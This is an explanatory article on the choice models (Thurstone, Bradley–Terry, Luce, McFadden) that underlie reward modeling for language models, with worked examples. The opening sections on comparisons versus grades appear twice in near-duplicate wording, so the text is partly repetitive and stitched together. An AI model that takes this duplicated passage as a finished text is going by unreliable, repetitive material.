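# Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Luce choice models as the statistical core of reward modeling

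## Comparisons, scores and the tuning of language models

Reward modeling is a method for training AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, fit a neural network (the reward model) that gives a prompt and response a single score, and tune a language model so that its responses get higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the rater who compares the responses may be a person or another AI system.

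Turning comparisons into scores requires a choice model, a rule that gives the probability that a chooser picks each option from a set. Between 1927 and 1974, psychologists, statisticians and economists devised the choice models now used in reward modeling. AI researchers adopted these models and their assumptions almost unchanged.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and for a while it was nearly all the training developers gave a model after pretraining on web text, but it is now only part of that later training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the later training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Comparisons are used in preference tuning, which aims to improve tone, clarity of explanation and other qualities that no program can verify.

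### Why raters compare instead of grading

Developers collect judgments of answers mainly because judging an answer is far easier than writing a good one. They can ask for a grade, say from 1 to 5, or show two responses and ask which is better.

Grades of 4 and 2 give both an order and a distance, while a comparison gives one bit. But grades are only as good as the rater's standard, which must stay the same across responses and from day to day. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on evaluating chatbots, argues that comparisons don't require a standard that holds across the whole dataset, because the rater judges only the responses being compared.

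In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) said they chose comparisons mainly because people make them much more consistently than they give absolute scores. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. The researchers also ran a version without people, in which a program supplied either each clip's true score or only a comparison of each pair. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because true scores varied so widely in scale that a network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

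Later work on language models points the same way, with some complications. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI study of models that criticise code, contractors saw four critiques of the same problem side by side and graded each out of 7. The researchers kept only the order of the grades within each set, because people grade more consistently within a set than across sets. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected scores for responses shown one at a time, on a scale of 1 to 7, and for responses shown in pairs. The two sets of scores implied different verdicts in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. Random choices between two verdicts would disagree only about half the time, so ties presumably account for part of the figure. The paper attributes the disagreement to people attending to different qualities when they see two responses side by side. If so, the format changes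 people's opinions, so comparisons do more than measure the opinions behind grades more accurately.

AI raters show a similar pattern. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two language models, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, judge descriptions of a simulated landing craft, and both were more accurate when they ranked the descriptions than when they scored them. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs derived from its scores were ties. A judge that bunches its scores at the ends of the scale loses the order among the items it scores alike. The margins are small and come from one toy task, so I would not take them as evidence for much beyond this mechanism.

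## Comparisons, scores and the tuning of language models

Reward modeling is a method for training AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, fit a neural network, called the reward model, that turns a prompt and a response into one number, and then tune a language model so that its responses receive higher numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the rater comparing the responses may be a person or another AI system.

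Turning comparisons into scores requires a choice model, a rule that gives the probability that a chooser picks each option from a set. Between 1927 and 1974, psychologists, statisticians and economists devised the choice models now used to tune language models. AI researchers adopted these models and their assumptions almost unchanged.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and for a while dominated the training that follows pretraining on web text, but it no longer does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has helped build several open models, divides this later training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Comparisons are used mainly in preference tuning, which aims to improve qualities that are hard to quantify, such as tone and clarity of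 explanation.

### Why raters compare instead of grading

Developers collect judgments of answers mainly because judging an answer is far easier than writing a good one. They can ask for a grade, say from 1 to 5, or show two responses and ask which is better.

Grades are reliable only if the rater applies the same standard to every response, from one day to the next. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on evaluating chatbots, argues that a comparison is local, so the rater needs no standard that holds across the whole dataset. Comparisons do appear to give less information, since grades of 4 and 2 give both an order and a distance, while a comparison gives only the order.

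In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) said they chose comparisons mainly because people made them much more consistently than they gave absolute scores. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games, and typically picked the better clip in three to five seconds. The researchers also ran a version in which a program replaced the raters and supplied either each clip's true score or only which clip in each pair was better. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true scores varied so widely in scale that a network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

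In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI study of models that criticise code, contractors saw four critiques of the same problem side by side and graded each out of 7. To compare two models, the researchers looked only at which model's critique got the higher grade, because people grade more consistently within a set of four than across sets.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters scored responses from 1 to 7, one at a time in one exercise and in pairs in another. The two sets of scores implied different verdicts in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. Choosing at random between two verdicts would produce disagreement only about half the time, so ties presumably account for part of the figure. The paper explains this by saying that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses side by side. If so, comparing responses changes people's opinions of them,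 rather than just measuring the same opinions more cleanly than grades do.

AI raters can also rank better than they grade. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) used two language models, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, to judge descriptions of a simulated landing craft. Both were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored them. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs derived from its scores were ties. The margins are small and the task is a toy, but the mechanism is fairly clear. When a judge gives many descriptions the same score near either end of the scale, those scores don't show how the descriptions rank against each other.

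Comparisons have drawbacks of their own. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that when an AI judge sees two responses together, it gives more weight to unimportant differences in tone or style and is more likely to favour longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Grades can also be cheaper. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats the two as complements, using grades to find the plausible contenders and comparisons to put close contenders in order. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) interprets a grade as a comparison with an imaginary item, which lets one model use both kinds of data. It identifies a setting in which a mixture gives more accurate scores than either kind alone on the same budget.

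Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons and treats grades as secondary data. Even when raters record how much better one response is, on a five- or eight-step scale, developers usually reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards the size of the preference, which then has to come from another source.

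### How wins and losses give the size of a difference

Inconsistency in raters' choices makes it possible to estimate how much better one response is than another. The models assume that each response has a latent score, an unobserved number that economists would call a utility, and that raters choose according to these scores with some noise. The noise covers everything that makes a rater's choices vary, including inattention, mood and a second reading of the prompt. A rater with no noise would pick the higher-scored response every time, so a hundred comparisons would come out 100 to 0 whether that response was slightly or vastly better. With noise, choices are split when the scores are close and become nearly unanimous as the gap grows.

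Human raters often disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers who compared summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

Turning a split into a distance requires a curve that links the two. The usual one is the logistic function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which takes any number and returns a probability. If response A has a score that is higher than B's by d, the probability that a rater prefers A is σ(d). At d = 0 that is one half, and it climbs towards 1 as d grows without ever reaching it.

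The inverse of the logistic curve converts a probability into log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters judge one pair 100 times and A wins 75, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so A's estimated score is about 1.10 higher than B's.

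| Wins for A in 100 | Odds | Log-odds (score gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Going from 50 wins out of 100 to 75 takes the same increase in score as going from 75 to 90, and the last few wins before unanimity require the largest increases.

Christiano and colleagues compare the idea to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* applies Elo ratings to models, giving model A a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) against model B, where R_A and R_B are their ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry curve in different units. A 75 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 Elo points.

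With one pair, reading off the log-odds is enough. With thousands of overlapping pairs a developer needs a general recipe, and the standard one is maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the observed verdicts are most probable. The single pair shows how it works. If the verdicts are independent and the gap is d, the probability of a particular run of 75 wins and 25 losses is σ(d)^75 × (1 − σ(d))^25. Logarithms turn the product into a sum,

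75 log σ(d) + 25 log(1 − σ(d)),

which has its peak at the same d. Its slope is 75 − 100σ(d), so the peak lies where σ(d) = 0.75, and d is again 1.10.

The sum is about −69.3 at a gap of 0, −56.2 at 1.10 and −62.7 at 2. Because these values are log-probabilities, the verdicts are roughly 480,000 times as probable at a gap of 1.10 as at a gap of 0.

That is strong evidence of a difference but weaker evidence of its size. The usual 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 0.65 to 1.55, which corresponds to win rates between 66 and 83 percent. If A had won all 100 comparisons, the likelihood would keep rising as d grew, and maximum likelihood would give no finite estimate. Because only the gap between the scores enters the formula, scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 101.10 and 100.

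### From comparisons to a tuned model

Before raters can compare answers, the developer needs a model that answers questions. A pretrained model instead continues the text it is given. Lambert gives the example of one that received the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to senators, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, whose training method became the template for the field. The first step was to fine-tune GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts.

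A language model in this role is a policy that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y given a prompt x. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference policy, π_ref.

Tuning then begins with the policy producing several responses to the same prompt, to which the developer may add responses from other sources. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, mixed summaries from the current policy with summaries from the initial policy, from various baselines and from the people who wrote the original Reddit posts.

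Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to compare pairs of samples and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking raters to rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Their comparison data covered 33,000 training prompts.

The next step is to train the reward model, which is usually also a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Developers fit its parameters by maximum likelihood, so that the difference between two responses' scores matches the log-odds that a rater would prefer the first to the second. They don't need 100 verdicts on each pair, because the network computes every score from the text, and training on one pair also changes the scores of similar responses, including ones that no rater has seen. Because the zero point is arbitrary,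 Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores to make the answers written by their contractors average 0.

Finally the developer tunes the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this would go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only near the kinds of text that raters judged. The remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

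reward for a response = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and β, the KL weight, sets the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the tuned policy is 20 times as likely as the reference policy to produce some response. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the response's score by about 0.3. The log ratio averaged over the tuned policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference policy and the less it can change to raise its score. Stiennon and colleagues also use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

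Developers can then repeat the cycle with samples from the new policy. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same volley going indefinitely.

In 2022, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with this recipe, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training has since gained many more stages. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last stage of training for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 combined such tasks with preference-based reward models.

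Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It still keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy.

In their standard form, both routes make three assumptions about the raters, whether people or machines. The first is that each response to a given prompt has a single score, its latent utility, and that every comparison reflects the difference between two such scores plus noise. The second is Luce independence, or the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same in every set that contains both. The third is that all raters share the same utilities, so any disagreement between them comes from noise rather than from a difference in what they value.

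## The choice models of Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce

Researchers first made these assumptions to study handwriting samples, tournaments, experimental treatments and commuters. A small example shows how their models relate. Suppose raters prefer response A to B in 75 percent of comparisons and B to C in 75 percent, and nobody has compared A with C. Each model converts the two win rates into scores, then uses the scores to predict how often raters would prefer A to C.

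### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. Psychologists already had laws about how people judge weights and shades of grey, which instruments can also measure. Thurstone wanted a method that would also work for handwriting, children's drawings and opinions on disputed public issues, which no instrument can measure. He later called the law's unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that the method still allows checks of internal consistency.

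Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions doesn't always pick the same one. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. He called this impression the discriminal process, and deliberately left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The most common impression of a specimen is its scale value, which corresponds to the latent utility of the previous section. The standard deviation of the impressions is the specimen's discriminal dispersion, which is large for an ambiguous specimen. On each occasion, the observer picks whichever specimen makes the higher impression. Economists later used the name random utility model for this kind of theory, in which the chooser takes the option whose score plus random noise is highest.

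Thurstone modelled the impressions as normally distributed. For a single observer, he treated this as a definition of the scale, since nobody can inspect the scale independently and find that the impressions have some other shape. Data could still count against the definition, because a spacing that makes the impressions of one specimen normal must also do so for neighbouring specimens, and it might not.

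The law itself follows from a standard fact about normal distributions. Let u_A and u_B be the scale values of A and B, s_A and s_B their dispersions, and ρ the correlation between their fluctuations. The difference between the two impressions is then also normal, with mean u_A − u_B and variance s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B. A wins whenever the difference is positive, so

P(A beats B) = Φ( (u_A − u_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B) ),

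where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. Thurstone used the law in the other direction, converting an observed win rate into a distance.

The correlation ρ allows for two opposing effects. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which makes ρ positive. But an unusually fine specimen can also make the one beside it look worse, which makes ρ negative. Thurstone expected this contrast effect to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey, and slight for complicated material such as handwriting.

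The general law has too many unknowns to be usable. Each pair of specimens supplies one win rate, but if each pair also has its own correlation, the unknowns will always outnumber the equations. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In Case I, a single observer makes all the judgments and every pair has the same correlation. With five specimens there are then ten equations and nine unknowns, so the problem becomes soluble. Case II applies the same equation to a group of judges who each see every pair once. Case III sets the correlation to zero, and Case IV adds that the dispersions don't differ greatly, which makes the equation approximately linear. In Case V all the dispersions are equal. If that common dispersion is the unit of measurement, the law shrinks to

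u_A − u_B = √2 · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of comparisons that A wins and Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ.

In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674, so A's score is about 0.95 higher than B's, and B's is about 0.95 higher than C's. A's score is therefore about 1.91 higher than C's. Dividing this gap by √2 and applying Φ gives a predicted 91.1 percent chance that A beats C.

Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling and expected Case IV to prove the most useful, but later choice theorists adopted Case V. Yellott (1977) showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that one of its simplifications loses no generality, since a correlation that is the same for every pair has no effect on the choices the model can produce. Such a correlation changes only the unit of the scale. For example, a generous mood that raises every impression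 equally cancels out when the judge compares them.

Case V's assumption of equal dispersions is a real restriction. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three specimens, each with a dispersion 1.5 times that of the one before. The second beats the first 71 percent of the time, and the third beats the second just as often. The gap between the second and third is 1.5 times as wide as the gap between the first and second, but people judge the second pair less consistently, so the win rates are the same. Case V would treat the two gaps as equal.

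### Zermelo's tournaments and the Bradley–Terry model

In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, better known for his work on set theory, took up the problem of rating the players in a tournament when they haven't all met equally often. He gave each player i a positive strength v_i and made the probability of a win equal to the player's share of the two strengths:

P(i beats j) = v_i / (v_i + v_j).

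In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the same formula, now named after them, in a paper on experiments that compare treatments in small groups, or blocks. When each block holds only two treatments, the experiment is a set of paired comparisons.

The score u_i is the natural logarithm of the strength v_i, so the formula becomes σ(u_i − u_j), the logistic curve of the previous section. Score gaps add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. If A is a 3 to 1 favourite over B, and B is a 3 to 1 favourite over C, then A is a 9 to 1 favourite over C and should win 90 percent of the time.

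Zermelo estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood. If w_ij is the number of times that i beat j, the log-likelihood is the sum, over all ordered pairs of players, of

w_ij · [ln v_i − ln(v_i + v_j)].

At its maximum, each player's actual number of wins W_i equals the number that the model predicts from the player's schedule:

W_i = Σ_j n_ij · v_i / (v_i + v_j),

where n_ij is the number of games between i and j. No general formula solves these equations, because each strength depends on all the others. Zermelo's remedy was to guess the strengths and improve the guess repeatedly by the rule

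new v_i = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (v_i + v_j)].

Each iteration raises the likelihood, and the strengths converge to the single set of ratios that maximizes it, as long as no group of players is unbeaten against everyone outside it.

Suppose the raters in the example made 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of B with C. A has 75 wins, B has 100 and C has 25. B has the most wins only because it took part in twice as many comparisons. If all three strengths start at 1, Zermelo's rule makes their ratios 3 : 2 : 1 after one round, 5 : 2.5 : 1 after two and about 6.4 : 2.7 : 1 after three. The ratios eventually converge to 9 : 3 : 1, but this is slow for a problem with only three items. In 2023 Mark Newman published a rearrangement of the same equations that converges much faster, and it needs only one round on this example.

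Researchers have since used the model to rank sports teams, animals in dominance hierarchies, academic journals and AI models. The Elo ratings from the previous section equal 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant, so A's rating would be 191 points above B's and 382 above C's.

Elo systems usually don't refit the whole history after each game. They move the two players' ratings by a small step:

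new rating = old rating + K·(result − predicted win probability),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. With K at 32, A gains 3.2 points for beating C, whereas C would gain 28.8 for beating A. The rule is a step uphill on the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of that one game, because the slope of ln σ(u_i − u_j) with respect to the winner's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the win.

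### Luce's choice axiom

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, wanted a theory of how an individual chooses from sets of any size. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), he proposed a constraint on choice probabilities, which an experimenter can observe, and made no assumptions about hidden impressions.

Write P_T(i) for the probability that someone offered the set T picks option i, and P_T(S) for the probability that the pick falls somewhere in a smaller set S inside T. When no choice is certain, Luce's choice axiom requires that for every option i in S,

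P_T(i) = P_T(S) · P_S(i).

Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability that a diner orders salmon from a menu must equal the probability that she orders any fish dish from it, multiplied by the probability that she would choose salmon from a menu of only the fish dishes.

A scale follows in a few lines. Let T be the set of all the options under study, and divide both sides by P_T(S):

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / P_T(S).

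The probability that the pick falls in S is the sum of the probabilities of the options in S. So if v_i stands for P_T(i), the choice probabilities for every smaller set are

P_S(i) = v_i / Σ_{j in S} v_j.

This is Luce's rule. When S contains only two options, it is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Multiplying all the v values by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. No other change is possible, because the odds between i and j when a chooser sees only those two must equal v_i / v_j, and the odds are observable. The v values therefore form a ratio scale, like length or weight: the unit is arbitrary, but it means something for one option to have three times the value of another. Taking logarithms as before turns the rule into

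P_S(i) = e^(u_i) / Σ_{j in S} e^(u_j),

which computer scientists call the softmax function. Language models use it to turn scores for possible next words into probabilities.

Luce independence follows from the rule. Dividing P_S(i) by P_S(j) cancels the sum and leaves v_i / v_j, whatever else the set contains. In the example the values are 9, 3 and 1, so someone choosing among all three responses picks A 69.2 percent of the time, B 23.1 percent and C 7.7 percent. If C is removed, its share goes to A and B in the ratio 3 to 1, and A beats B 75 percent of the time, as before.

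Luce's axiom is a much stronger assumption than the Bradley–Terry model, which covers only pairs. People's pairwise comparisons can fit Bradley–Terry perfectly even when their choices from larger sets violate Luce's rule. The economist Gérard Debreu warned in 1960 that such violations would occur when two of the options are similar.

### How Gumbel noise connects Luce with Thurstone

Luce noticed that his axiom gives almost the same answers as Thurstone's model of fluctuating impressions, although the two look unrelated. According to Yellott, Luce's book includes a table in which the axiom and Case V make virtually identical predictions for pairs. Two years before the book, Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had shown that a Thurstone model whose noise terms are independent and share one distribution agrees with the axiom on pairs exactly when the difference between two noise terms follows a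 logistic distribution. Luce then asked what distribution the noise terms themselves would need, and whether any distribution would reproduce the axiom for larger sets.

Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found one that does both. It is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that the noise is at most x equals

exp(−e^(−x)).

The distribution has a longer tail on the right and a variance of π²/6. Yellott calls it the double exponential distribution, and the economist Daniel McFadden called it the Weibull, a name statisticians now usually reserve for a different distribution.

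The proof is short. If Y is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution, like the time until a radioactive atom decays, then −ln Y has a Gumbel distribution. A chooser who picks the highest value of u_i − ln Y_i is therefore picking the highest value of v_i / Y_i, or equivalently the lowest value of Y_i / v_i. Each Y_i / v_i is itself an exponential waiting time, for an event that happens at rate v_i. The choice has become a race between alarm clocks that ring at random, and clock i rings first with probability

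∫₀^∞ v_i e^(−v_i y) · Π_{j≠i} e^(−v_j y) dy = v_i / Σ_j v_j.

The first factor in the integral is the probability density for clock i to ring at time y, and the product is the probability that every other clock has not rung by then. If clocks A, B and C ring on average nine, three and one times an hour, they average 13 rings an hour in total, and clock A rings first with probability 9/13.

The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes, derives the rule differently. It solves the case of two options, then uses the fact that the best of several options with Gumbel noise behaves like a single option with Gumbel noise. B and C together are therefore equivalent to one option with strength 3 + 1 = 4, which A beats 9 times in 13.

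McFadden made this result the basis of a practical method in economics. He described it in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published as a book chapter in 1974. At the time, economists mostly studied how much of something people buy, and their methods didn't suit a choice between driving and taking the bus. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. He also recalled applying the approach to travel in Pittsburgh in 1971, modelling whether people made a trip, where they went and how they got there.

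His main addition was to calculate an option's utility from its measured attributes, such as cost and travel time, each multiplied by a weight estimated from people's choices. If ten extra minutes of travel lower an option's utility by 0.5, making a bus route ten minutes faster would multiply the odds of taking the bus instead of driving by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The model can also make predictions for a railway line that doesn't exist yet, because it needs only the line's attributes. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's profile, *Daniel L. McFadden*, his work helped predict how many people would use public transport. A reward model has a similar structure, but a neural network that reads the text of a response replaces the weighted list of attributes.

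### Why pairs seldom distinguish the models

For the missing pair in the example, A and C, Bradley–Terry predicts 90.0 percent and Case V predicts 91.1 percent. The normal and logistic curves are both symmetrical and S-shaped, and when they are scaled to agree at 50 and 75 percent, they never differ by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Even if the two 75 percent figures were known exactly, a researcher would need more than 5,000 comparisons of A with C to have a good chance of telling the two predictions apart.

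The models are also hard to tell apart on real data. In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model in which each option has a threshold and a fluctuating level of excitation determines the choice. For pairs, it is equivalent to Thurstone's theory with exponential noise. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, it predicts that A beats C 87.5 percent of the time. Yellott reports that Dawkins's model, Luce's axiom and Case V all fit Dawkins's large collection of paired comparisons very well.

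The curves separate when one option is far better than another. If the chain in the example continued through D to E, with each response beating the next 75 percent of the time, Bradley–Terry would predict that E beats A once in 82 comparisons, while Case V would predict about once in 290. But comparisons this lopsided are hard to learn from, because a few careless clicks would hide the difference.

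Choices among three options are more informative. The table also includes a model whose noise follows the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, with the longer tail on the left.

| Noise | A beats C | A chosen from three | B chosen | C chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (Luce's rule) | 90.0% | 69.2% | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| Mirror-image Gumbel | 90.0% | 72.7% | 23.1% | 4.2% |
| Normal (Case V) | 91.1% | 71.5% | 23.2% | 5.3% |

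The two Gumbel models give the same probabilities for every pair, so no number of paired comparisons could distinguish them, but they give different probabilities for the three-way choice. Case V also violates Luce independence slightly. B is a 3 to 1 favourite over C when only those two are offered, but B gets more than four times C's share when A is also present. About 900 three-way choices would be enough to distinguish Case V from Luce's rule by how often people pick C.

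Yellott proved that, among models with independent noise from one common distribution, only those with Gumbel noise agree with Luce's axiom once the experiment includes choices among three options. For pairs alone, several types of noise agree with the axiom, including the mirror image of Gumbel noise and some much stranger distributions. Normal noise doesn't have this ambiguity, because no other distribution gives the same full set of predictions for pairs.

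Yellott also found a simpler principle that leads to Gumbel noise. Suppose a person chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Within Thurstone's framework, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of servings. The best of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by the logarithm of 10, so every drink gains the same amount. With normal noise, the best of ten draws varies less than a single draw, so the extra servings favour the drink with the highest score. Yellott remarks that Thurstone would in effect have discovered the choice axiom if he had picked Gumbel noise in 1927. He was unlikely to, because the distribution became prominent in statistics only in 1928.

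All of these predictions assume independent noise. Thurstone's general law does not, so it constrains the win rate for the missing pair much less. If all the dispersions are equal and only the impressions of A and C are correlated, A beats C 97.2 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.5 and 86.5 percent with −0.5. If the dispersions can vary too, the two 75 percent win rates are compatible with A beating C anywhere from 75 percent to almost 100 percent of the time.

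The top of that range could arise if C is a copy of A with a serious mistake added. Raters vary in how much they like the approach that A and C share, so B sometimes beats A and sometimes loses to C. But A beats C nearly every time, because it is better without the mistake whatever a rater thinks of the approach. A model with independent noise can't represent this, because it has no term for what two responses have in common.

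Economists wanted models with correlated noise for this reason, but the choice probabilities were hard to compute. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, judged that correlated normal noise had the greatest potential for a flexible model of choice, but found it impractical with more than four options because each probability required a multiple integral. Luce's rule needs only exponentials and a sum. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a practical way to estimate a model with correlated noise. They attributed the logit model's popularity to its computational simplicity and called its independence property quite unrealistic in many situations.

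### From single choices to rankings

Luce's rule extends naturally to rankings. The chooser picks a favourite from the full set, then a favourite from what remains, and continues until nothing is left. With three responses,

P(A, then B, then C) = v_A / (v_A + v_B + v_C) · v_B / (v_B + v_C).

This is the Plackett–Luce model, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett, who wrote about it in 1975. In the example, the expected order has a probability of 9/13 × 3/4, or 51.9 percent.

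| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 51.9% |
| B, A, C | 20.8% |
| A, C, B | 17.3% |
| C, A, B | 5.8% |
| B, C, A | 2.3% |
| C, B, A | 1.9% |

The ranking probabilities agree with the pairwise ones. The probabilities of the three orders with A above B add up to 75 percent, and those of the three orders with A above C add up to 90 percent. They agree because Plackett–Luce ranks the options in the order in which their alarm clocks ring, and ignoring one clock doesn't change the race between the others. A programmer can therefore draw a random ranking by adding independent Gumbel noise to each score once and sorting the results.

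The direction of the ranking matters, though. Suppose a rater works from the bottom, repeatedly removing the worst response, and these choices also follow Luce's rule, with each strength replaced by its inverse. All the paired win rates stay the same, but the order A, C, B has a probability of 20.8 percent and B, A, C has 17.3 percent, while the table has these two values swapped.

Luce had proved in 1959 that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose people choose the option with the highest impression as best and the one with the lowest as worst, and the two kinds of choice agree on pairs. Then both can follow the axiom only if all the options are equally good. Yellott attributes the problem to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution. Picking the lowest impression is equivalent to picking the highest under the mirror-image distribution, which doesn't satisfy the axiom. The normal distribution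 is symmetrical, so Case V doesn't have this problem.

### Variation within a person or between people

A 75 percent win rate for A could mean that every rater prefers A three times in four, or that three-quarters of raters always prefer A. Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce had different views of what was random.

Thurstone's general law describes a single observer who judges the same pair repeatedly and whose impressions fluctuate from one occasion to the next. Case II replaces the repetitions with different people, which Thurstone recognised required the further assumption that impressions are normally distributed across the group. He thought this assumption was probably safe for lifted weights. He was less sure about handwriting and English composition, and accepted it there only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

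In Zermelo's model, the players' strengths are fixed and the results of their games vary randomly. Bradley and Terry's formula gives the probability that one treatment is preferred to another, and it can describe repeated verdicts from one judge or single verdicts from many. Luce's theory concerned individual choice, but his axiom restricts only the choice probabilities and does not explain what produces them.

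McFadden needed variation between people, because standard economics assumes that each person has stable preferences and acts on them. He could still use Thurstone's mathematics because, as he pointed out in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, drawing a new utility function for the same person at every choice is formally equivalent to drawing a new person with a fixed utility function at every choice. The noise in his travel models can therefore represent differences in taste that the researcher can't observe.

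The equivalence holds when each person makes one choice, but fails when the same people judge the same pair again. If every rater prefers A with probability 0.75, independently each time, a rater's two verdicts will match 62.5 percent of the time. If three-quarters of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, the verdicts will always match. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the overall win rates puts A's score 1.10 above B's in both cases.

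The two explanations also differ on the missing pair, A and C. If all the variation comes from fixed differences between people, we can conclude only that at least half of them prefer A to C, because at least half must prefer both A to B and B to C. Bradley–Terry's figure of 90.0 percent depends on an assumption about how tastes are distributed across the group, and we can't test that assumption by comparing only A with B and B with C.

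## How the choice model became the reward model's loss

The original Bradley–Terry model has a separate score for every option, so it can't rate an option that nobody has compared. McFadden's travel models avoided this problem by calculating utility from an option's attributes, and statisticians made the same change to Bradley–Terry. In 1973 A. Springall analysed an experiment in which people compared the flavour strength of gels with different concentrations of flavouring and gelling agent. Springall made the score a quadratic function of the two concentrations, so the fitted function could score a gel that nobody had tasted.

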